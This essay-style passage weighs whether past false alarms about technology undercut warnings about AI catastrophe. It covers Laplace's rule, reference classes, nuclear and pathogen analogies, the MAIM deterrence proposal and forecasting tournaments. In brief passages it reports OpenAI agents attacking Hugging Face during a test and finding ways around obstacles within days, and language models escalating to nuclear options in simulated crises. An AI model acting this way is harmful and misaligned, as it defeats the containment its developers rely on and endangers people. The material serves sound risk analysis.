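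The companies also have mixed motives. A firm might hold these exercises to prepare lawmakers for a disaster it believes is coming, or because it wants to write its own rules, and the exercises alone are not enough to tell which. Many insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or by October 2027 at the latest, but "major event" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether one had happened.

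## Whether past false alarms count against the warnings about AI

For a century, prominent people have predicted that some technology would soon ruin civilisation, and so far none has. Sceptics about AI start from this fact. Many of the people who gave the earlier warnings were eminent, well informed and confident, so eminence and confidence are poor signs that a warning is right. The warnings about AI come from similar people and also concern a future that nobody has seen. Unless there is some reason to think these warnings are better than the earlier ones, a listener should expect them to be wrong too.

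The argument is useful to people who can't judge the technical case. A voter who doesn't understand machine learning can still notice that predictions of doom have a bad record.

### What the sceptics claim

Mueller has collected some of the most confident predictions that failed. Shortly after the Second World War, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything people call life was close and unavoidable. Joseph Grew, a veteran American ambassador, considered a war with the Soviet Union certain. Jonathan Schell wrote in his best-seller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that people would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons, but humanity has survived and still has them.

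Mueller's best evidence that the world was more stable than the people giving the warnings believed is the end of the Cold War, which settled the division of Germany and the Soviet occupation of eastern Europe with very little violence. But he also agrees with a *New York Times* editorial of September 2026 that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. The warnings were unnecessary if the world was stable all along, but if people avoided disaster by restraining themselves, they probably did so partly because somebody had warned them, and ignoring the next warning would be a mistake.

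James Lewis of CSIS gives a longer and looser list of catastrophes that he says never occurred. It includes the zombie apocalypse, which nobody seriously forecast, and the energy crisis, although there were energy crises in 1973 and 1979, which industrial society survived. He also counts a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, because Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. That figure roughly matches the confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million extra deaths in the first two years, which is much closer to the forecast.

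A bigger problem for Lewis's argument is that he exempts nuclear war. He accepts that it was a real existential threat even though it never happened, so he can't call a warning false merely because the catastrophe hasn't come. He needs another reason to class AI with peak oil instead of nuclear war, and he offers little beyond asserting that the fear has no basis in fact. Mueller is more consistent, because he doubts the nuclear danger too.

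Ben Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, thinks such arguments usually show convincingly that a catastrophe is possible in principle, but then conclude without good reason that it will happen soon. He gives two examples from AI. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a long forecast of when AI would transform the world. She based it on a path that she called relatively unrealistic but used because it was simpler to analyse. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, later needed a clarification that 2027 was only its single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor complains that such caveats keep careful authors from ever being proved wrong.

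This is a good objection to forecasts with dates, which AI researchers have a poor record of making, but a weaker one to warnings without dates. People can also measure how fast AI is improving, as METR did at Anthropic, so the claim that powerful AI is coming soon no longer rests on theory alone.

Harper is often closer to the people who give the warnings than to the sceptics. He wants governments to take AI and other existential risks seriously and to pay for work on them. But he objects to certainty about doom. People who are convinced that humanity is doomed by its own flaws have no reason to act, so the panic itself makes disaster more likely. One of his examples is the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save them from annihilation. Atomic weapons were built within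 twenty years, but humanity has so far survived.

Another version of the argument comes from research on children and the media. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, described a cycle with four stages:

1. People become worried about what a new technology is doing to the young.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which makes them popular, and ask scientists for the answer.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology.
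4. Before they can give useful advice, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that.

In 1941, for example, the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Parents later feared that children would become addicted to television, video games and smartphones.

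These panics are poor precedents for an extinction warning, because nobody expected radio to kill millions of people. Orben also found that evidence did not end any of them. People moved on to the next technology, so the fears that faded were not necessarily wrong. She also takes seriously the opposite danger, that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society may depend on it too much to control it.

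### Putting a number on the record

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule in the eighteenth century for turning a record like this into a probability. Suppose that something has happened s times in n cases, and that beforehand every probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. The chance that it happens in the next case is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an event has never happened in n trials, the estimated probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). This estimate averages all the probabilities that might be true, weighting each by how likely it makes the clean record. High probabilities make a clean record unlikely, so they soon count for very little, but they never drop out altogether.

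Under Laplace's rule, twenty failed warnings give the next one a 1/22 chance of being right, or 4.5 per cent. That is low for most purposes but very high for extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, it means about 370 million expected deaths. It is also nearly half the 10 per cent that Mueller calls extravagant, although his figure is for a single decade and Laplace's rule has no deadline.

If only three of the twenty cases are really similar to AI, the chance rises to one in five. The choice of cases seems to decide the answer, but it matters much less to somebody who doubted the danger from the start:

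| Similar cases, all without catastrophe | Laplace's rule | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 20% | 7.7% | 0.97% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 3.3% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The last two columns use 1/(n + 10) and 1/(n + 100), as though the person had already seen 8 or 98 more cases without a catastrophe. In the top row, where there are no cases, the original rule gives an even chance that the first technology anybody fears will end in catastrophe, which is absurd. Much of the 20 per cent in the next row comes from that starting point, and very little comes from history. The record hardly changes the estimate of someone who starts from 1 per cent, whichever cases they count.

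The rule also assumes that every case had the same unknown chance of catastrophe, which can't be true of both comic books and hydrogen bombs. It requires a list of separate, finished cases, but fears of nuclear blast, fallout and winter could count as one warning or three, and the nuclear case isn't finished because nuclear war is still possible. So the 4.5 per cent is useful mainly as a reply to people who think a run of false alarms makes the next warning negligible, not as a serious estimate of the danger from AI.

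### Which cases are similar?

People can usually find a reference class that supports what they already believe. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a 2009 blog post, gives climate science as an example. If climate scientists are grouped with mainstream scientists, who are usually right, their critics can safely be ignored, but someone who groups them with prophets of doom can reach the opposite conclusion without examining any temperature data.

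AI risk can also be compared with past events other than warnings. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) treated superhuman AI as the arrival of a more capable species and asked what share of existing species die out when that happens. One of his comparisons was with the large animals that disappeared soon after humans reached a new continent. North America lost more than two-thirds of its genera of large mammals around that time, though a changing climate probably contributed. But fewer than 2 per cent of all mammal species have died out since 1500, so the answer depends heavily on which animals are counted. The analogy is also imperfect because people design and train AI, and the extinct animals had no such influence over humans.

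A class of past cases can also mislead when every case in it had the same outcome. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza virus, similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19, and one of them died. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that American officials knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. Epidemics also seemed to come every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so the next looked about due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, some 200 million people. About 40 million were vaccinated, a few of them died as a result, and the epidemic never came.

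If the officials had used the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 as their reference class, Laplace's rule would have given them an 80 per cent chance of another. The same calculation gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe after three cases without one, and that figure deserves no more trust than the 80 per cent.

A better way to choose cases is to ask what caused their outcomes. Famine forecasts failed because harvests grew faster than populations, which has nothing to do with AI. The feared gas bombing largely did not happen, partly because both sides could retaliate, and that is relevant only if an AI catastrophe would start with a decision by a government that feared retaliation. Few cases remain after this test, and the argument then depends more on their details than on their number.

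### What an unreliable alarm can show

Imagine 1,000 new technologies, 10 of which could cause a catastrophe. People warn about 9 of those 10, and also about 297 of the 990 harmless ones. A warning then raises the chance that a technology is dangerous from 1 per cent to 9/306, or 2.9 per cent. If people were more nervous and warned about 891 of the harmless ones, the chance after a warning would be 9/900, or 1 per cent, the same as before the warning.

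In this example, a very high rate of false alarms makes a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it gives no more reason to think the technology is safe than if nobody had warned about it. A warning would be evidence of safety only if people were more likely to warn about harmless technologies than dangerous ones. Sceptics can therefore fairly say that the number of frightened people is no reason to be afraid, but they go too far when they infer from past false alarms that AI is safe.

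Many technologies have transformed the world without destroying civilisation, so the share of such technologies that would destroy it is probably small. This is a reason to start with a low estimate of the risk from AI, but it would be just as strong if nobody had ever given a false warning.

### Missed dangers and forgotten harms

Examples of failed warnings don't show how often warnings fail, because other warnings were right. Cigarettes and leaded petrol killed millions of people, and governments took decades to act on the evidence. To show that people worry too much, a sceptic would have to compare the number of false alarms with the number of neglected dangers.

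People who fear AI make the same mistake when they cite Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed useful atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which nobody doubted. But experts can also be right, as they were when they said perpetual motion was impossible.

In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 objects that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true. Coffee houses did foster revolution, writing did weaken the habit of memorising long poems, and machines did put textile workers out of work. Britain had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1820 and just over 40,000 in 1850. When Lewis says that fears of automation have always proved wrong, he means that the economy created other jobs, but these often did not help older weavers.

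This is a fair correction to the sceptics' lists, and algon33 admits that the prophets exaggerated the harms and missed most of the benefits. But it is little help with extinction, because nobody would be left afterwards to decide that the technology had been worth the harm, as later generations did with books and coffee.

Nobody would survive to see a forecast of human extinction come true, so the failure of all such forecasts to date may be weaker evidence against new ones than it looks. But this doesn't excuse most of the failed predictions, which were about disasters that many people would have survived. Baldwin feared for European civilisation, and Ehrlich feared that hundreds of millions of people would starve.

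### Warnings from the people who build it

Many of the people who warn about AI helped to build it, and they know better than most what it can do. The warnings to parents about radio, by contrast, did not come from the companies that made radios.

People who warned about technology they were building have a mixed record, though a better one than outsiders. Some of the physicists who made the atomic bomb warned in 1945 that it would lead to an arms race, and it did. The programmers who worried about the year 2000 had found a real fault. But Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was mistaken, and so was the fear among Berg's colleagues that his research might cause an epidemic. Among outsiders, Ehrlich, a butterfly specialist, wrongly predicted mass famine, and the people who thought a collider might destroy the Earth were also wrong. These examples are too few to give a success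 rate, but the builders could test both of their mistaken fears, and within a few years they had good evidence that the fears were groundless. AI researchers have found no such test, and they still disagree about the danger; Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, has compared the fear of AI doom to old fears about coffee.

The builders' opinions are also less independent than a long list of signatures suggests. According to Landau-Taylor, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's predictions that superhuman AI was close inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to found the companies now developing it. People who already believe that AI will be immensely powerful and dangerous are more likely to start or join such a company, so the builders' agreement is partly a result of who chose to enter the field. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone an expert on whether armies,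 power grids and governments could withstand it.

Critics add that AI companies profit from alarm. Lewis writes that companies have learned to use people's taste for apocalypse to attract attention. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, which impresses investors, and strict rules may burden small competitors more than large ones.

The charge has some force against the companies but much less against everybody else. Wiener and Good gave their warnings decades before anybody had such a product to sell. Harper notes that Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google to speak about the danger. Companies also usually have a motive to play down the dangers of their products. A tobacco company that admitted cigarettes kill would have lost customers at once. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that some firms recruited reputable scientists to defend products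 that might be harmful.

An AI company that warns about future models loses much less, since it isn't selling them yet and can present itself as the responsible one. General statements about extinction from company heads therefore deserve little weight, though a specific and embarrassing report, such as OpenAI's account of how its agents attacked Hugging Face, deserves more. Where critics are right to suspect the motive, they have removed a reason to believe in the danger, but they haven't shown that the warning is false.

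### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Both sides in this argument mostly choose examples that suit them. The nearest thing to a systematic count of false alarms comes from health and environmental regulation. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found 88 and checked each against the scientific evidence. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67 per cent) that the risk did not exist.

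| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | about a third | acid rain |
| Undecided | about a third | mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Not a false positive for some other reason | most of the rest | the MMR vaccine and autism, nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight |

The result is striking because most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles, many of them by critics of regulation, who presumably chose examples they thought were strong. But the count of four is misleading because it excludes false alarms that led to no government restrictions. One of these was the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, which frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children.

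The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the standard of proof. Showing that something is harmless is difficult, and when Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer. False positives make up about 12 per cent of the cases in which the evidence settled whether the risk was real. If the undecided third of cases all turned out to be harmless, the share would be about half. At least one of them has moved that way, since a 2024 review for the World Health Organization by Ken Karipidis and colleagues concluded that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

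Cox (2007) made a more damaging criticism in *Regulatory False Positives*. He accused the reviewers of labelling risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm. In some cases, he wrote, they had treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, or an ambiguous statistical association as a proven cause. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms.

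Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution, but their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. They collected alleged false alarms, not a random sample of all warnings, so the 88 cases don't show how often warnings are false. They did show that lists of false alarms can include many real and unsettled dangers, as Lewis's list does.

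None of the 88 cases threatened civilisation, and nobody appears to have compiled a comparable list of technologies that people expected to cause a catastrophe. Such a list would have to use warnings published at the time, because later writers remember the ones that suit them. For each warning, it would record how the harm was supposed to happen, how likely those giving the warning thought it was and by when, whether the technology's builders agreed, and whether an expert could have refuted the argument that year. The list might settle some disputes about how often outsiders and builders are right, but there have probably been only a few dozen warnings this detailed, and perhaps only a handful about technologies much like AI.

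### How far the record should move a reader

The record of false alarms should make anyone who is almost certain that AI will end in catastrophe less confident, because people with excellent credentials have been almost certain before and were wrong. It is also a good reason to distrust forecasts that name a year. But it gives someone who puts the chance at a few per cent very little reason to change that estimate, and it can't justify an estimate of zero. Landau-Taylor usefully advises holding out for an argument that covers every step from the technology to the disaster. The existing arguments about AI still rely on inference for some steps, especially the last ones.

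Past false alarms are also a reason to look for precautions that do little damage if the danger isn't real. In March 1976 a member of the committee that recommended the swine flu campaign suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. David Sencer, who ran the government's disease control agency, thought it would then take too long to distribute. He had some reason to, since in the 1957 pandemic doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the worst outbreaks began. The committee never properly discussed the idea. Because the epidemic never came, waiting would have spared 40 million people an unnecessary injection, though the government would still have paid for the vaccine.

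## How AI compares with nuclear weapons and pathogens

Few of the warnings on the sceptics' lists were about anything much like AI, so how AI would cause harm matters more than how long the lists are. The 2023 extinction statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which people understand much better. Whether lessons from those dangers apply to AI depends on how similar the three are in practice.

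| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mechanism understood? | Very well, except for the soot | In outline, but not for a particular new germ | Poorly for loss of control, better for misuse |
| Has it done harm at scale? | Yes, in two cities | No, but natural pandemics have | No |
| Must somebody intend it? | Somebody must launch, perhaps by mistake | No, a leak is enough | Not for loss of control |
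| How much warning? | Minutes for missiles, longer for a crisis | Little before the first infections | Unknown |
| Does deterrence work? | So far, between governments | Partly | Perhaps on governments, but not on accidents |
| Can outsiders detect it? | Fairly well | Badly | Data centres yes, a model's abilities no |
| Ordinary benefit | Little from the weapons | Large, from the same biology | Large and growing |

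Physicists can calculate fairly well what a bomb of a given yield will do to a city, and the damage in 1945 matched their calculations. Biologists know how infections spread, but they can't reliably tell from a genome how contagious or deadly a new germ will be. Nobody knows of an epidemic caused by an engineered germ, though the natural influenza of 1918–19 killed tens of millions of people. AI has caused nothing comparable. Developers can measure what a model does in tests, but they can't deduce from its design what it will do elsewhere. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is therefore weaker than the evidence for nuclear weapons or pathogens. Nobody had seen an atomic bomb explode in 1944 either, but physicists had a well-tested theory of what it would do.

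A nuclear war starts only if people launch weapons, though a false warning may lead them to do it. A virus can escape from a laboratory and spread without anyone deciding to release it. Loss of control over AI would be more like the escape, because it could happen to a developer who was trying to prevent it. But a virus gets past obstacles only through mutation and selection, while the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out ways around obstacles within days. Methods that contain pathogens may therefore fail against AI.

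Missiles take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but the crisis before a war would probably last days or weeks. Doctors usually notice a new disease only once it is spreading. Companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 faster than any earlier vaccine, but Britain still began vaccinating eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. With AI, small incidents might give years of warning, or the systems might improve so fast that there would be almost no warning.

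Deterrence works on people who have something to lose and expect others to find out what they did. Governments with nuclear weapons fit that description well. A government that released a contagious pathogen would endanger its own population, but a sect that looks forward to the end of the world has less reason to hold back. Threats might make governments and companies more careful with AI, but they can't prevent a mistake, and nobody knows whether they would affect a system already out of control.

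AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence if leaders relied on its advice. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 experiment with twelve newer models gave similar results.

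Inspectors can check compliance with limits on nuclear weapons by measuring them. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and according to Fujimoto and Benz inspectors told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Biological weapons are much easier to hide, and the Soviet Union concealed a weapons programme within Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons but easier than biological ones. The largest data centres are easy to spot, but one that is training a dangerous model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. A finished model is also hard to track because it is a file that people can copy.

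A country can give up nuclear weapons without giving up nuclear power, but harmful uses of biology and AI are harder to separate from beneficial ones. The knowledge that helps somebody design a vaccine may help somebody else design a weapon, and an AI model that can repair software can usually attack it. Strict controls on either field would therefore block far more beneficial uses than nuclear disarmament does.

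On most of these points, AI is more like engineered pathogens than nuclear weapons. But people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have looked for lessons mainly in nuclear history.

### Forty-three attempts to learn from the bomb

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works of this kind. She searched two large indexes of scholarly literature, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. A work qualified if it was mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on nuclear technology, strategy or history. She left out those that hardly engaged with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. The rest addressed four problems:

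1. **The early years of a technology.** Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past even the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.
2. **Rivalry between states.** Eoghan Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races with models of competition for patents. In their model, safety research can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.
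3. **International agreements.** Many authors propose a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Others would control advanced computer chips as governments control uranium, though chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive.
4. **Safety rules within a country.** Some authors would require AI developers to show that their risks are below a set limit, as nuclear plant operators must. Others want to adapt nuclear liability law, which makes operators pay for accidents up to a limit and requires them to carry insurance.

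Critics of the analogy with nuclear weapons often object that AI is mostly civilian software built by private companies. They also point out that governments disagree about AI's dangers, whereas nobody doubted what the bomb could do after Hiroshima. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear weapons changed over decades, while AI might change substantially before diplomats finished negotiating a treaty.

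Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful. People can use concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence and stability, to describe a rivalry precisely even when it works differently. They can also learn from policies that failed, and ambitious proposals become more respectable because governments once took similar ones seriously. She argues that even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

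She is right that a comparison can be informative without being close. But if the analogy is useful both where the cases agree and where they differ, it is hard to say what would count against it. Comparing AI with aviation or vaccines might teach more, but a review limited to works that draw on the nuclear case can't show whether it would. Most of the proposals are also still untested in practice.

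### The Baruch Plan

The boldest nuclear precedent dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reasoned that inspectors alone could never be sure that a civilian nuclear plant wasn't helping to make weapons, so it proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. His version also barred countries from vetoing their own punishment for violations. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

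The Soviet government wanted the opposite order, with the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed first. At the end of December a United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb less than three years later.

In one of the works Hatz reviewed, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers supported once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If they are right, China is unlikely to accept an agreement that freezes AI development while American companies are ahead.

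But the Soviet Union already had a bomb project and spies inside the American one, and Stalin might have rejected any plan. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history Hatz also reviewed, blame secrecy, American domestic politics and fears about sovereignty as well. They warn against concluding too much from a single case, but see some encouragement in it, because for a few years after 1945 governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

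### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Where Baruch's plan relied on an international authority, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed to rely on threats. They were the director of the Center for AI Safety, a former head of Google and the future chief AI officer of Meta. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they asked how states could avoid a dangerous race to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They called their answer "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. It would work as follows:

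1. One country comes close to having superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals fear that it will dominate them, or that it will lose control of the system and endanger everybody.
3. They sabotage the project, starting with covert operations and cyberattacks and, if those fail, bombing data centres.
4. Because governments expect this response, none of them tries to race ahead.

The third step differs sharply from nuclear deterrence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that the Cold War stayed stable because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other could still retaliate. Under the AI proposal, governments threaten to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference. They say they used the nuclear parallel to explain the idea, and they compare the sabotage to American efforts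 to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a better precedent, but their results have been mixed. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the American AI safety institute MIRI, cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment machines but probably hit only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The essay argues that sabotage would delay an AI project but not stop it, partly because developers can restart training from a saved copy.

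Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. If the punishment for building superintelligence is the loss of the project, a country that stops voluntarily loses about as much as one that carries on and is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful if it slows a race down, because a country that expects sabotage must spend heavily on protecting its data centres. An attack could also lead to war, so racing ahead would risk more than the project. The risk of war makes the threat more frightening but less believable, because the attacker would face the same war.

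Rivals would also need to know when to attack. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less to train than American ones. A government might miss such an advance and let a rival win, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a threat and start a war.

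Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as the signal to attack. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They add that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be. But a nationwide blackout would be obvious, whereas AI may take over research gradually. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could not determine whether AI progress at the company had doubled in speed, and a hostile government's spies would probably know less.

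Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, used three personal guesses to estimate how likely such a stand-off is, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which he described as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But on his own definitions the delay needs only the first two steps, so its probability should be 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

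Mazarr draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would justify an attack. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect data centres and other infrastructure so that neither could gain much by breaking the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, want governments to avoid heavily protecting AI projects, because rivals might take it as a sign of a bid for dominance.

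### Nuclear winter or electricity?

*Today's AI Threat*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than a sudden war. It expects damage to spread through connected systems in complicated and uncertain ways, for example through disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken democracy. It warns that all-or-nothing thinking about nuclear war made the arms race more dangerous, and that the same kind of thinking could make AI more dangerous.

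This analogy is a useful reminder that most of the deaths might be indirect, as in a nuclear famine. But nuclear winter would begin with a sudden war, and scientists can trace each step from burning cities to failed harvests. Nobody has traced a comparable path from disinformation to billions of deaths, so the analogy may make these harms seem larger than the evidence supports.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They treat the invention of new methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy as separate stages. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to rearrange buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for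 similar reasons, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous. That would give society time to find and correct faults.

They also doubt that AI safety can depend mainly on the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, so spam filters and bank security checks may be better defences. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted developers. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* takes a similar view of competition with China, describing it as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, while American security officials are preparing for a sprint to a single invention. If it is a marathon, no country will suddenly win, and there is much less reason to bomb a rival's data centre.

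The evidence from 2026 supports part of this view, since in two cases capable models achieved much less in practice than their abilities suggested. AI sped up Anthropic's progress far less than employees thought it had sped up their own work, and it gave novices in the biology trial little help in the laboratory.

But slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection from dangers that arise inside an AI company. Developers can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, including for AI research, which is one of the uses that most affect the risk. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so caution among customers could not have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the harm was small and that OpenAI found and repaired the faults, as engineers do with other technologies. That is less reassuring if the next failure could be too large to learn from.

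*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its worst risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects and to earlier computing in how it develops. Makrehchi suggests tests for whether AI has stopped being a normal technology. One is whether AI systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight. People still directed Anthropic's research in late 2026, so AI had not met this test. Another is whether harm grows faster than the ability to control it. The incidents of 2026 were small, but reviewers kept finding weaknesses in the defences, so it is less clear whether AI has met this test.

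Makrehchi is less convincing when he says societies have absorbed every past upheaval into new institutions. One of his examples is the exchange of plants, animals and diseases after Columbus reached America in 1492. European states absorbed it, but the Aztec empire didn't survive it, and disease and conquest killed most of the people in the Americas. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the Aztecs to illustrate what might happen to a country if only its rival had superintelligence.

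### What forecasters thought in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the only large exercise to estimate the probabilities of all three dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran it from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, mostly on AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes for accuracy, so on the long-range questions the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast.

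The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with those of the specialists in each subject in the expert columns:

| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
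| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts gives an AI catastrophe roughly an 18 per cent chance of ending in extinction, and a nuclear one about 2 per cent. These figures are only rough, because the ratio of two medians need not match what any one person believed.

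The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every danger in the table, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap on AI. The experts may know more, but people who think a danger is serious are also more likely to study it. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had made accurate forecasts on questions that resolved within a few years, but nobody knows whether that skill extends to events many decades away.

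In a follow-up published in 2024, the institute asked eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics to examine their disagreement for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably exist by then. They disagreed more about how quickly it would change the world and whether people would keep control, and debate could not resolve those disagreements.

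In the tournament's short-range forecasts, both superforecasters and experts expected much slower progress in AI than has occurred. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. On four AI benchmarks that the institute checked that year, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and AI experts 24.6 per cent.

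AI's progress on olympiad problems weakens the argument that AI is safe this century because it will improve slowly. But solving olympiad problems is very different from killing a tenth of humanity, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions. The institute also found no clear relation between people's accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so the results so far don't show which group judged the larger danger more accurately.

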